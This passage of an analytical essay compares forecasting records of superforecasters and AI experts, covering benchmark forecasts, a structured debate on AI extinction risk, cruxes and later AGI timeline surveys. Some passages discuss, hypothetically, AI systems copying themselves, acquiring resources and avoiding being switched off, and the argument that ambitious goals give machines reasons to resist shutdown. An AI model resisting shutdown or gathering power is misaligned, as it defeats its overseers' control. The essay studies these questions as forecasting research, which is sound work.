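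By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

On all six of these questions, experts expected more change than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. So a general habit of expecting either rapid change or little change isn't a skill. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public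 did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. FRI attributes part of the rules' success to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

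FRI also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the tournament doesn't show that better forecasters are more or less worried about the long run. It also doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for judging long-range risk, because the participants differed little in measured accuracy and most had been tested on a mixture of subjects. Someone with real foresight about AI could have lost that advantage on questions about hydrogen prices.

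### How much four benchmarks can show

The AI results look very bad for the superforecasters, but how bad depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If they were unrelated, multiplying each group's probabilities shows that superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and experts about 1 in 500. These outcomes would then favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65.

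The outcomes were almost certainly related. Language models that get better at exam questions will probably also get better at mathematics, so one mistake about the pace of improvement could have skewed all four forecasts. The probability of all four outcomes can't exceed that of the least likely one, which for both groups was the Olympiad gold. If the four always occurred together, their joint probability would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. The right ratio is unknown but presumably lies between 3.7 and 65.

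Calibration is even harder to judge. A person who divides possible test scores into ten ranges and gives each 10% may be perfectly calibrated, despite giving only 10% to the range that occurs. The scores were higher than both groups anticipated, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration. But this amounts to roughly one or two independent surprises, which a well-calibrated group will sometimes have. FRI also singled out these four benchmarks as surprising, so they may exaggerate the errors on AI questions in general.

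The benchmark results support a modest correction. Anyone who relied on either group's 2022 forecasts of AI capabilities should have expected faster progress afterwards, and the superforecasters' forecasts needed the larger correction. The results are much weaker evidence about the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

For the second study, FRI chose people who disagreed strongly and gave them much more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 worried participants, AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the worried participants.

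The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics questioned AI risk specialists and read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each tried to summarise the other's view and find out what would change it. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

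| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, which was that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. The check described in the previous section also failed slightly here. When asked about particular policies, worried participants often hadn't expected the adoption of those policies to change their estimates much, but the prospect of regulation alone then changed some estimates a good deal.

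The two sides understood each other, and by the end each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. The gap between them also did not depend on whether a few people might survive in remote places. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median worried participant gave 32%.

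The study is good evidence that hearing the arguments is not enough to change sceptics' minds. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because FRI chose participants for their disagreement and most had long been thinking about such questions. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### Which news would change their minds

Events might settle a dispute that arguments don't. Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. Most would be answered by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much each answer should be expected to change people's estimates, based on the size of the change and how likely it is.

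One crux brought the sides together more than any other. Would METR, or a similar group, conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory? Consider a sceptic and a worried participant to whom the study gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
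| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find these abilities. At that probability, the expected gap between the pair is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. By the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%. Almost all of the reduction comes from Yael worrying less if METR finds nothing.

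The median sceptic would have reacted to the discovery more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. As the previous section explained, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%, so they can't expect any foreseeable event to move it far.

Several popular topics mattered little. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if AI wrote journal articles and top-ten apps by itself, or if the US government required tests before companies released AI systems.

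For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would raise their estimates if the tournament's median superforecaster came to give extinction at least a 5% chance. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. It is sensible to trust people who reason well, because they will presumably have seen something that changed their minds. But if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to move, the median may not move for a long time.

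### The next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

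They had reasons for allowing such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might keep needing people, as they have with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI that can't handle physical things would struggle to gain power over them. Companies and governments might also decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 4%. Each is a reasonable cause of delay, but a gap of 350 years also requires that machines able to do nearly all of the world's thinking would do very little to speed up the rest.

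FRI also asked about a wider group of severe outcomes. It included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10:

| At least one severe outcome from AI | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40% because they are medians of separate answers, which needn't add up to the median of the total.)

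80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to the last row, noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because FRI changed both the outcome and the period. Widening the outcome accounted for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates. The worried group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for severe outcomes by 2100. In percentage points, widening the outcome increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced it to 10. The sceptics' 30% over a thousand years may express little more than a refusal to rule anything out so far ahead.

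The groups disagreed most clearly about growth. The median worried participant put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070 at 43%, while the median sceptic put it at 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11%, below the lowest in the worried group, 15%. Even if such growth happened, the participants would still disagree about the danger. Of the 22, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI was very powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control it.

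### How each side handles a radical claim

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humans will die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

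A worried participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, whereas worried people do the same with what must go right for it to survive. If four things must go wrong, each with a 30% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. If three things must go right, each with a 60% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is 22%, so the chance of catastrophe is 78%. No step in either calculation sounds unreasonable, so a reader could accept whichever one they saw first.

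Anyone can test their own reasoning by making both lists. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, but here they are 0.8% and 22%, which leaves 77% unaccounted for. The missing probability must belong to ways of dying that the first list left out, or ways of surviving that the second left out. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report that anyone reconciled the two calculations, although doing so would probably have taught participants more than another exchange of arguments.

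The sceptics distrusted untested theory. As Blake put it, "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". They had read the argument that almost any ambitious goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They accepted that this was possible, but had seen no demonstration that it was likely. Several mentioned that old technologies linger and new ones take longer to spread than their inventors expect. One recalled the fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

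Worried participants replied that past technologies were a poor guide because none of them had been cleverer than people. They preferred to compare AI with the arrival of humans, which had often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. The worried participants answered that an AI could wipe people out without hating them if it wanted the resources they live on.

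The comparison with extinct mammals is stronger than Blake allowed, because people can cause an extinction without intending to. It is still an awkward reference class, because every case involves the same intelligent species, humans, and many less intelligent animals survived. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. Reference classes should inform estimates in this way, but unfortunately this happened only once.

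Some sceptics were concerned about the risk even though they gave it a low probability. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. People can therefore want similar policies even when their probability estimates are far apart.

### The expert panel since 2025

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also answered the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, about a set of very hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after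 the survey closed.

A reader objected that the test set contained only 15 problems. According to this reader, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was only two more than the earlier models combined. The forecast was still wrong, because FRI had asked about the best single system, whose score rose from one problem to five. But the reader is right that the test is crude. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. The miss is better evidence when combined with the earlier ones from the tournament, because all of them were in the same direction.

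In April and May 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. It used Nate Silver's scale of technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers:

| Expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
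|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of watching AI seem to have narrowed it, which four months of debate in 2022 had not done, though these questions were about AI's importance, not its danger. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

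On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, which is roughly what "transformative" means. Superforecasters put that chance at 31.5%. The sceptics of 2023 had given a 2% chance of explosive growth by 2070. These forecasts come from different groups and needn't conflict, since agriculture never made an economy grow by 15% in a year.

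The panel also forecast AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

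People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI usually leave out the "if". Combining the medians gives the following rough figures for experts:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall (multiplied by 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, but a 20% chance by 2039 is still far too high to treat it as a problem for the next century.

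Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts look cautious compared with the trends. When the survey began, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that each later doubling will take about two and a half years or more. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. If the seven-month pace continued, AI would get there in the second half of 2027.

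The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and some individuals may have been consistent even if the medians were not. But before the survey closed, METR had already put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, close to what the panel had predicted for December. One might have expected forecasters who were less accurate than simple trend lines in the tournament to stay closer to those lines.

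### Too much normality or too much argument

One reading of this record is that sceptics assume too readily that the world will stay normal. They underestimated AI on every benchmark that FRI highlighted, and the superforecasters on the panel have since changed their forecasts more than anyone else. The opposite reading is that worried people trust long arguments that nobody has tested. Experts also overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture the most, and a forecast of no change was more accurate than most individuals over the 38 questions.

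The evidence supports the first reading on the speed of AI progress. It does not strongly support either reading on whether AI will be dangerous, because faster progress may or may not make AI more hostile. But some of the sceptics' reasons for expecting little danger before 2100 did depend on speed. One sceptic, with the alias James, said his view would be substantially different if the question concerned the 22nd century or later. If AI arrives decades sooner than he thought, he should move some of the risk he expected later into this century. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 7.6% for this century and 12% for 2100 to 2200. If the 12% is spread evenly and everything happens 50 years sooner, the figure for this century rises to nearly 14%. Faster progress does not weaken James's other reason, that killing everybody is very hard.

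The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% also leaves almost no room for error in their own reasoning. A sceptic who gave the worried group a 5% chance of being right, and took its 20% as the correct estimate in that case, would have to estimate at least 1%. Staying at 0.12% means giving the worried group a chance of less than 1 in 160. Such high confidence is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' repeated claim that nobody can forecast this far ahead.

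A worried participant who gave the sceptics an even chance of being right would fall from 20% to about 10%. This kind of averaging always favours the higher number, so anyone could abuse it by announcing a frightening probability. The other side should therefore get its 5% only if there is evidence for trusting it. There was some here, since the experts in the tournament had been less wrong about AI's progress, although they were mostly different people from those on the panel. It fell far short of certainty, because neither the tournament nor the panel had tested any part of the argument about what an AI would want.

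More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so only a yes would strongly favour one group, the experts.
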